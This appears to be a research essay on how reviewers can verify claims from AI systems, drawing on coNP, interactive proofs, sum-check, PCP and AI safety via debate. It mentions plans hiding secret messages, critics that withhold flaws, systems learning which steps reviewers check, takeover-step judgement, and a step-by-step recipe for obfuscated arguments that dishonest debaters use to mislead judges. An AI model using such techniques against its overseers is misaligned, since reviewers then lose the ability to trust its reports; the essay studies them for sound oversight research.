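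The claim "This plan hides no harmful step" is harder to check. One commenter in the same thread gives the example of a plan whose ordinary text could encode a secret message, and calls the claim that there is no such message "more co-NPish than NP-ish". The commenter says that even if the plan is innocent, seeing it doesn't make its innocence easy to verify.

The claim that a plan's text hides no harmful message fits the form above if y is a method of decoding the text and Flaw checks whether the decoded message is harmful. But a secret key as long as the text can turn it into any message of the same length, so the claim would be false for every plan. Flaw therefore has to accept only decoding methods much shorter than the messages they produce, and someone has to decide how much shorter.

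Some claims of this kind in mathematical research need no such decision. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Computer scientists use reductions to show that one problem is at least as hard as another, as Cook did for Satisfiability. The January 2026 blog post *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* analysed how hard it is to check a proposed reduction.

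In the simplest case, two Boolean circuits, C and D, define the two problems. Each circuit computes one output bit from n input bits. A proposed translation M is correct if, for every n-bit input y, it finishes within a given number of steps, its output has the right length, and C(y) = D(M(y)). A single y that fails any of these conditions refutes M. Confirming M by trying every input takes 2^n tests, which is more than a billion for n = 30.

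The post proves that this checking problem is coNP-complete, so every coNP problem translates into it. The proof uses a simple case in which M leaves its input unchanged and D always outputs 1. M is then correct exactly when C also outputs 1 on every input, so a general method for checking reductions would recognise tautologies.

In practice, researchers publish a reduction with an argument that it works for all inputs, and reviewers read that argument instead of testing inputs. If NP ≠ coNP, some correct reductions have no short argument that they work, but researchers can choose a reduction that has one. An AI system that found reductions by trial and error might submit one that passes every test but be unable to explain why.

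### Letting AI critics find the flaws

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano argued about this problem using the example of software security. Wentworth wrote that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano agreed for arbitrary software, and said verification is hard there because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness in a single place, while the defender has to cover everything.

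But Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison for delegating work to AI. He wrote that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but in practice quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. AI systems could therefore search for problems, and people would only have to confirm the ones reported. If the reasoning behind a report is too hard to follow, the AI that made it can prove the problem exists by breaking into the system.

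Some evidence suggests that finding flaws is the slow part. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) cites figures from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. On average, vulnerabilities in open-source projects went undetected for more than four years, even though anyone could read the code. A fix usually followed in just over a month. The average includes only flaws that someone eventually found, so it can't show how many remain. Critics that find flaws faster would be useful.

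Confirming a report is not always as easy as Christiano suggests. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?* describes a report that an AI system wrote about htmltree, a small command-line program. The report included a working demonstration in which the program followed a link to another file even though the user had set the -f option. The report described this option as a security control against following such links, but the program's manual says only that it tests whether something is a plain file. The demonstration worked, but it didn't show a flaw, because nobody had promised that -f would stop the program from following links.

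In *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept*, the programmer Seth Larson describes another common pattern, in which the demonstration code contains the weakness that its author blames on the project. The security consultancy SRLabs warns that automated systems can produce plausible reports with little effort, while the software's maintainers have to do the work of checking them.

Christiano's claim was about correct reports, so these cases don't contradict it. But they show that someone who relies on AI critics also has to reject incorrect reports, and can do this with little effort only if everyone knows what counts as a flaw.

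### When the critic has nothing left to report

A commenter raised a more serious objection to Christiano's proposal, in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system looks for the next one. The commenter asked how this loop could ever end in a justified belief that the software does exactly what its users want. People can check each reported problem, but not the system's claim that none remain. Repairs may also interfere with each other. For example, it is trivial to design a medical test that never misses a disease, or one that never raises a false alarm, but much harder to design one that avoids both errors.

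How much the loop helps depends on why the critic misses things. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each round of review has an even chance of finding each remaining flaw, regardless of what earlier rounds found. The chance that at least one flaw remains is about 27% after five rounds and about 1% after ten. That would be good enough for many purposes, but it wouldn't prove that the program has no flaws.

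The calculation fails if the critic has a blind spot. A flaw that the critic can't recognise will survive a thousand rounds, and an adversary who knows the critic well would hide a flaw there. The critic might also find a flaw and not report it. In all these cases the reviewer sees no reported flaws, just as they would if the program were perfect. A central difficulty for debate is that a flaw may exist that no critic can find.

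Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes a similar point about security in general. He argues that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that some precaution is necessary, because that would take an example of a system that is secure without it, and observation couldn't establish that the system was secure. His argument doesn't rule out proofs, which don't rest on observation, but a proof covers only the kinds of attack that its assumptions describe.

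Christiano's proposal is therefore a good way to improve a plan, but it can't on its own show that the plan has no flaws. Where a missed flaw could do irreversible harm, the client would still want an argument that covers any flaws no critic has reported.

### Objections to every plan, and replies to every move

So far the plan has been fixed. A client who asks an AI system to find a safe plan is interested in a larger claim, that some plan survives every objection:

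**∃plan ∀y Flaw(plan, y) = 0**

Theorists place claims of this form in a class called Σ₂ (sigma two), one level above NP and coNP. A claim's level depends on how often it switches between "there exists" (∃) and "for every" (∀). An NP claim has only ∃, a coNP claim has only ∀, and a Σ₂ claim has an ∃ followed by a ∀. Σ₂ contains all of NP and coNP, and theorists believe it is larger than either.

In an NP problem, finding a solution also provides the certificate. With a Σ₂ claim, if the AI system provides a plan, that establishes only the "there exists" part, and the reviewer still has to establish the "for every" part, which is a coNP claim. Reductions have the same structure. Checking a given reduction is in coNP, and deciding whether one of limited size exists is in Σ₂.

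In this example, checking a plan belongs to a lower level than deciding whether a good plan exists, which fits the slogan that checking is easier than solving. But checking can be easier than solving and still be far too hard for a reviewer to do in practice.

Plans that play out over time against an opponent add more levels. To show that a chess move leads to a forced win, a player needs an answer to every reply, then an answer to every reply after that, and so on. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the board, no fixed level is enough for such games in general. They belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. With thirty possible moves at each of ten turns, there are about 590 trillion lines of play, but a computer can go through them one at a time, so it needs memory only for the current line and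 its place in the search.

The commenter who called the hidden-message claim "co-NPish" suggested that some judgements about AI plans are like this. One example is deciding whether a series of actions is the start of a plan for world takeover, which the commenter described as "potentially more like P-space". Renting servers or opening a bank account is harmless in most plans, but whether it is harmless in a particular plan depends on what the system could do next and how others could respond.

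This is only a resemblance, since the world has no rulebook that lists the legal moves. But it explains why a reviewer may understand a single step completely and still be unable to judge it. As with loops in a program, a restriction can make the question easier. If a system can act only through a small set of commands, and none of them can give it new permissions, its permissions never grow, however many commands it runs. The reviewer can check each command once and doesn't have to work out the system's strategy.

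## Interactive proofs: checking by random questions

Every certificate so far has been a written document that the checker reads by a fixed procedure. In an interactive proof, the checker can also toss coins and ask questions of another party, called the prover. The prover may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, while the checker still has only polynomial time.

Suppose Anna can't tell red from green, and Ben says her two socks are different colours. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben has to say whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he is right every time. If the socks are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If he keeps answering correctly, Anna can become almost certain that the socks differ, even though she can't see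 the difference.

Completeness and soundness now hold only with high probability. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) uses a definition in which an honest prover convinces the checker of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover convinces it of a false claim with probability above 1/3. The checker can make both kinds of error as unlikely as it wants by repeating the conversation and taking the majority result. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs.

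If the checker tosses no coins, interactive proofs cover only NP, because the prover can work out every question in advance and write down all its answers as an ordinary certificate. Interactive proofs in which the checker never accepts a false claim also cover only NP, so going beyond NP requires accepting some risk of error, however small.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The claim that two graphs are isomorphic is an NP claim, with the relabelling as its certificate. The claim that they are not isomorphic is a coNP claim. Checking it by trying every relabelling would mean ruling out about 2.4 × 10^18 of them for graphs with twenty points. Nobody knows of short certificates for non-isomorphism in general.

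The interactive proof for it comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991). Take a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point lies on two lines. The protocol works like this:

1. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
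3. The prover says which graph the checker started from.
4. After k such questions, the checker accepts if every answer was right.

For example, the checker might send the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. Points 1, 4 and 6 form one triangle and points 2, 3 and 5 form another, so the prover answers "the triangles". Identifying the graph can be very hard when the graphs are large, but the protocol allows the prover as much computing power as it needs.

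Now suppose the claim is false because both graphs are hexagons with different labels. A random relabelling of one looks the same as a random relabelling of the other, so the message contains no information about the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it is right half the time. The probability that it answers all k questions correctly is 2^-k, which is less than one in a million for twenty questions.

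This protocol works only if the prover can't see the coin. Its record also can't convince a third party, because the checker knew the right answers before asking and could have written the whole conversation alone.

### Counting solutions modulo 17

Graph non-isomorphism is a fairly special problem. The sum-check protocol works for any claim about how many solutions a logical formula has, including the claim that it has none. The four-clause formula from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand:

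(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y)

The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) describes the translation. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes a times b. Since "a or b" means a and b are not both false, it becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

| Clause | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| x or y | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) |
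| x or not y | 1 − (1 − x)y |
| not x or y | 1 − x(1 − y) |
| not x or not y | 1 − xy |

If x and y are each 0 or 1, every polynomial in the table is 1 when its clause is true and 0 when it is false. P(x, y) is the product of all four, so it is 1 for a pair that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other pair. The number of solutions is therefore P(0, 0) + P(0, 1) + P(1, 0) + P(1, 1), which the prover claims is 0.

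P also has a value when x is 3, even though "x = 3" makes no sense in the logical formula. The checker's random questions are about such values. To keep the numbers small, both sides work modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. For example, −12 becomes 5, because −12 + 17 = 5.

The prover first sums P(x, y) over y, leaving x as a variable, and sends s1(x) = P(x, 0) + P(x, 1), which simplifies to 2x(1 − x). The checker confirms that s1(0) + s1(1) = 0, as the prover claimed. It then picks a random value for x from 0 to 16. If it picks 3, then s1(3) = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17.

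The prover now has to justify the 5. It sends s2(y) = P(3, y), which is 2y⁴ + 13y³ + 2y + 11 modulo 17. The checker confirms that s2(0) + s2(1) = 11 + 11 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. It then picks another random number, say y = 5, and finds that s2(5) = 6. It also works out P(3, 5) for itself from the table. The four factors are 10, 11, 13 and 3, and their product is 4,290, which leaves a remainder of 6. This matches s2(5), so the checker accepts.

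Suppose instead that the prover claims the formula has one solution. It can't send the true s1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 0 instead of 1. It has to send a different polynomial, such as 3x − 2x². The right-hand column below shows what happens if the checker picks the same random numbers:

| | True claim: no solutions | False claim: one solution |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | 2x − 2x² | 3x − 2x² |
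| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Its value at x = 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Second polynomial | 2y⁴ + 13y³ + 2y + 11 | 2y⁴ + 13y³ + 5y + 11 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Its value at y = 5 | 6 | 4 |
| P(3, 5), worked out by the checker | 6 | 6 |

The dishonest prover passes both addition checks. But the first lie commits it to 8 where the correct value is 5, so it has to lie again in the second polynomial. The second lie commits it to 4 at y = 5, where the checker can see that the correct value is 6.

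### Why a larger prime helps

If the checker happens to pick a number at which the false and true polynomials have the same value, a dishonest prover can answer truthfully from then on, and the checker will accept the false claim.

Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points. Each variable in the example appears in four clauses, so the checker allows polynomials of degree up to 4. At most 4 of the 17 possible choices therefore help the prover in each round. A prover that lies as well as possible escapes detection with probability 120/289, or about 42%.

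The checker also has to reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise, a prover could send a polynomial of degree 16 that differs from the true one only at x = 1. It would pass the addition check and go undetected 16 times out of 17.

According to a lecture by Katz in *ZK Proofs*, the chance of accepting a false sum is at most the sum of the variables' degrees divided by the prime. In this example the bound is 8/17, or 47%, slightly higher than the actual chance for the best possible lie. If the two sides use the prime 2^61 − 1 instead of 17, the bound falls below 4 in 10^18, and the checker does only a little more arithmetic.

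The prime also must be larger than any possible count, because a formula with exactly 17 solutions would seem to have none if the count were taken modulo 17. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the prover chooses the prime and uses a Pratt certificate to prove that it is prime.

The protocol saves more work on larger formulas. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three parts each has a truth table far too long to write out. In the sum-check protocol with a prime just above 2^100, the prover sends 100 polynomials with at most 1,300 coefficients in total. The checker does 100 additions, evaluates each polynomial at one point, and works out P once. Its chance of accepting a false count is below 1 in 10^27.

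### What a conversation can establish

Babai tells the history of these results as a fable. King Arthur orders the magician Merlin to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees at once that it can't be done, but Arthur has no time to look through every possible set of couples. Merlin then finds 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies, which is a short certificate that no arrangement exists. Next Arthur wants a seating plan for the Round Table in which no knight sits beside an enemy. No such plan exists, but Merlin knows of no short certificate for this, and he goes to prison. He gets out centuries later, after learning from an e-mail about a new protocol that lets him convince Arthur by answering questions.

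An e-mail on 13 December 1989 announced the protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. They write that, until then, theorists generally believed that IP was not much larger than NP and that the hardest coNP problems had no interactive proofs. The new protocol showed that every coNP problem has one.

Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir announced that the same was true of everything in PSPACE, the class that contains the chess-like games in the previous section. He published the proof in *IP = PSPACE* (1992). IP can't be larger than PSPACE, because a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can go through all the possible conversations one at a time and work out the prover's best chance of convincing the verifier.

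To extend the method from counting to games, Shamir also had to handle claims that switch between "there exists" and "for every". For each variable, "there exists" becomes a sum of the values at 0 and 1, as in sum-check, and "for every" becomes their product. The final number is 0 exactly when the claim is false. But every product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after fifty products the prover might have to send about 10^15 coefficients. Shamir avoided this by renaming variables so that none passes through more than two products.

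So if Flaw is a fast procedure, the claims "this plan has no flaw" and "some plan survives every objection" both have interactive proofs. A reviewer could become practically certain of either claim, even if it has no short written proof.

The conversation has to be fairly long, however. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. Wu's lecture notes, *The sum-check protocol*, explain why nobody expects to fix this. If coNP problems had interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds, the series of classes that starts with NP, coNP and Σ₂ would collapse to a fixed level, which most specialists think does not happen.

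A record of the questions and answers also can't convince someone who didn't take part, because anyone who knew the questions in advance could have written false answers to fit them. Lund and colleagues distinguish interactive proofs from "publishable proofs", which the prover writes down once and anyone can test years later with fresh coin tosses. Nobody knows how to write publishable proofs for coNP claims in general.

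### Checking a program by its own answers

In the protocols so far, the checker needs a powerful prover, but Lund and colleagues point out that a program under test can sometimes be its own prover. Their main example is the permanent, a number computed from a square table. If the table records which knights and ladies like each other, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, its permanent is the number of ways to marry everyone so that each couple like each other.

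Suppose someone gives a client a program meant to compute permanents. To check its answer for one table, the client runs the protocol and sends the program every question meant for the prover. The program can take the prover's place because an honest prover only has to compute the permanents of other tables. The client gets strong evidence either that the answer is right or that the program gets some table wrong.

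Babai also describes how to repair a program with rare errors. Let A be the table the client cares about, with n rows, and let B be a table of random numbers. The client asks the program for the permanents of A + B, A + 2B, A + 3B and so on up to A + (n + 1)B. Each of these tables is random on its own, so a program that fails on only a tiny fraction of tables will probably get all of them right. The answers are points on a single polynomial, and its value at 0 is the permanent of A.

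The client gets a reliable answer about table A without relying on the program's answer for A, and no single question reveals which table matters. People who use an AI system they don't trust would like a similar method. But this one depends on the permanent being a polynomial, so that the answers to random questions determine the answer for A. It's hard to see how answers about random plans could show whether one particular plan is safe.

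### Proofs that a reader can spot-check

A few years after IP = PSPACE, the same algebra led to the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, a result about written proofs. The course notes *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation* credit it to two papers, one by Arora and Safra and the other by Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy.

By the PCP theorem, every NP claim has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can test by reading a constant number of positions, no matter how long the certificate is. The checker uses about log n random bits to choose those positions, where n is the length of the claim. It still has to read the whole claim.

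Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, imagines a mathematician who circulates a several-thousand-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can rewrite the proof, without making it much longer, so that readers can check it by looking at only 300 randomly chosen bits. They will always accept the rewritten version of a correct proof. If the hypothesis is false, the probability that they will accept is about 2^-100, whatever text the mathematician sends them.

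This seems impossible at first, because a single wrong line can invalidate an ordinary proof, and a reader who checks only a few lines will usually miss it. A record of a computation has the same weakness. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, quoted in Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity*, called computation "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", because a tiny change can turn a rejected computation into an accepted one.

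The solution is to encode the certificate so that a small change to it alters most of the encoded text. For example, the numbers 4 and 7 are the values of the line 4 + 3t at t = 0 and t = 1. We encode them by writing down the line's values modulo 17 for every t from 0 to 16. If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the line becomes 4 + 4t. The two lines agree only at t = 0, so 16 of the 17 values change.

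Longer messages need polynomials of higher degree. A polynomial of degree 199 can encode 200 numbers. If the prime is about 20,000, the encodings of two different messages agree in at most 199 places, about 1% of the total. A reader who compares them at one random place has about a 99% chance of noticing that the messages differ.

The readers in Arora's example have no correct version to compare with, so they need two further tests. The first checks that the text is close to some valid encoding, since a cheat could send a text that encodes nothing. For example, if f is supposed to be a certain kind of linear function, the readers pick two random inputs z and u and check that f(z) + f(u) = f(z + u). If at least 20% of the values of f would have to change to make it linear, f fails this test at least 10% of the time, and the readers can repeat the test to make detection more likely. The second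 checks that the encoded certificate satisfies the claim.

The PCP theorem shows that a written proof can be rewritten so that checking it takes much less reading, but it doesn't supply the proof. If there is no proof of reasonable length that a plan has no flaw, there is nothing of reasonable length to rewrite.

### A prose argument of 200 steps

An AI system might give its reviewer a 200-step argument, in ordinary English, that a training method is safe. If one step is wrong and the reviewer examines five at random, the chance of missing the error is 97.5%. The reviewer would have to examine 100 steps to have an even chance of finding it.

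The results in this section avoid this problem under four conditions:

- The claim has an exact statement.
- An algebraic encoding spreads any error widely.
- The prover can't predict the checker's random choices.
- The prover has enough computing power to answer.

The first is a serious obstacle for prose. At the end of sum-check, the checker has to work out P(3, 5) for itself, and it could not do this if "satisfies the formula" were a matter of opinion. Arora makes the same point about the PCP theorem, which needs proofs in a formal system "since computers do not understand English". *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, describes a version of the protocol in which the checker accepts numbers that are only nearly equal, to allow for rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. This version still needs an exactly defined polynomial, so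 it does not tolerate vagueness.

Encoding doesn't help with prose either. A computer could easily encode the 200 steps as values of a polynomial, but this would only help a reader detect changes to the text. The PCP theorem also relies on rules for when one line follows from another, and a computer can turn those rules into equations. Nobody has such rules for inferences like "this experiment suggests that the model is honest".

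Cross-examination works somewhat like sum-check but lacks its guarantee. A witness who lies about being at home on Tuesday may have to lie about the weather, the neighbours and the phone bill, much as the dishonest prover in sum-check has to follow one lie with another. Questioning an author about a weak step can also expose it. But in sum-check every undetected lie leads to another with a known probability, and the last one is about something the checker can compute. A witness can say "I don't remember", and a false step in an argument may have few consequences that a reviewer could check. Debate uses two competing provers partly to improve on this.

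It is much easier to ask a prose author unpredictable questions. A reviewer can wait for the final text and then have a computer choose at random which steps to examine. The order matters because a dishonest prover can prepare for a question it knows is coming. If the prover in the example had known that the checker would pick x = 3, it could have sent 2x(1 − x) + 10(x − 3). This passes the addition check for one solution and has the correct value, 5, at x = 3, so the prover would never have had to lie again. An AI system trained on the reactions of human reviewers might similarly learn which steps they tend to question. Random selection would protect against that, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who looked at the bad step and didn't see what was wrong with it.

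Even for exact claims, the prover may not have enough computing power. In the example with 100 variables, the prover's first message is a sum over 2^99 combinations of values, far too many to go through one at a time. Lund and colleagues note that even when the claim is only that a formula has no solutions, their prover has to answer counting questions that are probably much harder. An AI system that has found a clever reason to think a plan has no flaw may therefore be unable to run the protocol. The protocol would still be sound, because a weak prover might lead the reviewer to reject a true claim but would not make the reviewer more likely to accept a false one.

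For this reason, much recent work is about computations that are feasible but need a lot of computing power, where a customer pays someone else to run a program and wants to check the result. Even then the prover can be a bottleneck, because, as *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out, it may need more than polynomial time even if the original problem doesn't. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the development from sum-check to modern systems that produce short proofs without any back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

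In automated research, an AI agent could, in principle, use such a system to prove that a benchmark score it reported came from running the stated code on the stated model, if the proof didn't take too much computation to produce. The reviewer would then not have to repeat the run.

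## Debate: two opposed provers and a limited judge

In an interactive proof, the checker has only its own random questions with which to catch a lying prover. Debate adds a second prover, who gains by exposing the lie. The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
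4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both systems better at winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears four statements, although a full comparison would cover beaches, weather and every other destination. If both debaters are good enough, four statements can be enough, because a debater with a stronger reply would have used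 it. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better by watching them play one game.

### From P to PSPACE

To see how far the game could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues extend their comparison with P and NP, in which a fast algorithm H stands in for the human judge. H now reads the question q and the debaters' moves, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. The more moves the debaters make, the harder the questions that H can settle:

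| Moves | Claim | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the judge approves |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂ | Two-move games |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | Σₙ | n-move games |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same form, with more moves for longer questions | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

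In a two-move debate, Alice proposes a plan, Bob names a suspected flaw, and the judge has to check only that flaw. This can settle the claim "some plan survives every objection" because Bob does the search for flaws that a lone reviewer couldn't finish.

The theorem in the last row says that optimal play solves any problem in PSPACE. The proof takes three lines:

1. By a standard textbook result, every problem in PSPACE has an H and a polynomial number of moves such that the answer to q is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.
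2. Let Alice choose each value that follows "there exists" and Bob each value that follows "for every".
3. If the formula is true, Alice can always choose a value that keeps the rest of it true, so H outputs 1; if it is false, Bob can always keep it false, so H outputs 0.

For example, in ∃x ∀y (x or y), Alice picks x = 1 and wins whatever Bob picks.

A single prover who answers random questions already reaches PSPACE, so adding Bob doesn't enlarge the class. But with Bob, nobody has to turn the claim into a polynomial. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", but take them to show that, in theory, the ability of the AI systems, not that of the judge, limits what people can supervise.

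### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about the number of primes in a range. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob names a half where she is lying, and they repeat the step on that half.

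| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

The dispute is now about whether 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3, and Alice loses. If she had said six at the start, she could have given the correct count at every step, and Bob would have had no error to show the judge.

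For numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds. The judge does 100 additions and tests one number, whereas the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps, or about a million billion. As in the sum-check protocol, each lie forces Alice to tell another, until she tells one the judge can detect. Unlike the sum-check verifier, the judge doesn't need random numbers to expose a lie, because Bob knows where the lie is and follows it.

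### What the theorem assumes

The theorem and the example depend on three assumptions:

- Both debaters play optimally, so Bob finds a lie whenever there is one.
- The judge is right about the small question at the end.
- The claim breaks into parts, and a false claim always has a false part.

Counting primes satisfies the assumptions about the judge and the parts. The assumption of optimal play is harder to meet because Bob has to know the true counts. For numbers up to 2^100, he would have to do those 2^50 steps himself.

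A conceptual claim is one that people support by arguing about ideas when no decisive proof or experiment is available. One example is the claim that an AI system is dishonest if it says only true things but leaves out whatever would change the listener's mind. Two debaters might narrow this to whether leaving out a relevant fact can ever be deception. That question is short, but the judge has no method for settling it comparable to dividing 9 by 3. The assumption that the judge can settle the final question therefore fails, even though the debaters have narrowed the dispute.

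The other assumptions hold only in part. The primes from 1 to 8 and from 9 to 16 don't overlap, and their counts add up. But the word "deception" may mean different things in different parts of an argument, so every part can sound true even when the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge also can't assume optimal play, because the best objection to a conceptual argument may be one nobody has thought of yet.

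Irving and colleagues point out that a judge doesn't always have to understand the subject. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, and a judge who doesn't know what the words in it mean may still see whether it is valid. This works well for mathematics, but people who argue about concepts often accept each other's inferences and disagree about a premise.

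### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people played the game. They gave human debaters physics problems that were too hard for the judges to solve. Dishonest debaters at first got away with evasion and ambiguity, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. One of the new rules was cross-examination. If Alice uses an ambiguous word, Bob can later ask a copy of Alice what she meant by it, and the copy doesn't know how the debate went after that point. She therefore can't choose whichever meaning has become convenient. (With human debaters, a teammate who has read only the earlier part plays the copy.)

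The new rules didn't solve one problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither side could say where. The method is simple:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
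3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend both of these statements in the same way, and so on.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has a large stock of false claims to use as premises.

Both sides can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, just as a computer can show that 8051 is not prime without finding a divisor. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime p greater than 2. But 2^8050 leaves a remainder of 2,274 when divided by 8051, so 8051 is not prime. A computer finds this remainder in about a dozen squarings.

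Suppose Alice nevertheless argues that 8051 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 44 and none from 45 to 89. Any composite number has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90 here. Bob knows that at least one of Alice's two statements is false. The number is small enough that he can try every possible divisor and find 83.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A similar test quickly shows that it isn't prime. If Bob could always tell which half of the range contained a divisor, he could factor the number in about a thousand halvings, but factoring numbers of this kind is believed to be infeasible. He can only guess, so the judge will almost certainly end up looking at a true statement.

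Alice can make the same complaint about Bob. His argument includes a proof that his test works, and she can say that some part of the proof must be wrong but she doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano concede that this trick probably wouldn't succeed, because Bob could explain to the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be easy to find, whereas a divisor of RSA-2048 would not. In the physics debates, they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

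### One false claim in a million

They also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim P. Alice picks some statement Q that neither side can settle and replaces P with two claims:

- Q implies P.
- (Q implies P) implies P.

If both are true, then P is true. "Q implies P" is false only when Q is true and P is false, which gives these possibilities:

| P | Q | Q implies P | (Q implies P) implies P |
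|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

So a true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. Alice can split each of these again, with a new Q each time. If she starts with a false claim, after twenty rounds she has 1,048,576 claims, exactly one of which is false. To find it, Bob has to know whether Q was true at each of the twenty splits that lead to it. If he can do no better than a coin toss on each Q, his chance of finding the false claim is less than one in a million.

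Honest arguments about physics can also be long, and one mistake can ruin them. Barnes and Christiano expanded two honest arguments less than halfway, and each already contained around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. They call this requirement "probably unreasonable".

A commenter suggested debating whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy, without being able to prove it to a layperson. Another commenter suggested that each side first write out its whole argument so that the other side could quote from it. This works only if the argument is short enough to write down.

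Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only claims in the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and make rare errors. Debate was attractive in theory because it extended what a judge could check from NP to PSPACE. Most of that gain disappears when the debaters have realistic power, so a claim again needs something close to a certificate.

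### Limiting the honest side's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and look for the best debate within it. Their conference slides start from the familiar slogan "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one". The paper goes further and makes checking a solution take less work than reading it.

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must be able to win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, so a dishonest debater can't win by making the argument too hard to refute. But Alice, the debater who makes the argument, has to write it out in enough detail that a person could check every step, even though nobody will check them all.

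The simplest version uses cross-examination. Alice writes down all T steps needed to check the argument. Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, but the number of human judgements stays constant.

The debate model represents human judgement as a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask it any short yes-or-no question, but they cannot see how it reaches its answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main results about single provers, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem, do not hold in general when a computation can consult such a box. Two opposed provers can still make checking efficient, because Bob only has to point to a bad step. Debate is therefore better suited than sum-check to arguments in prose, where a person's opinion is the only test of a step.

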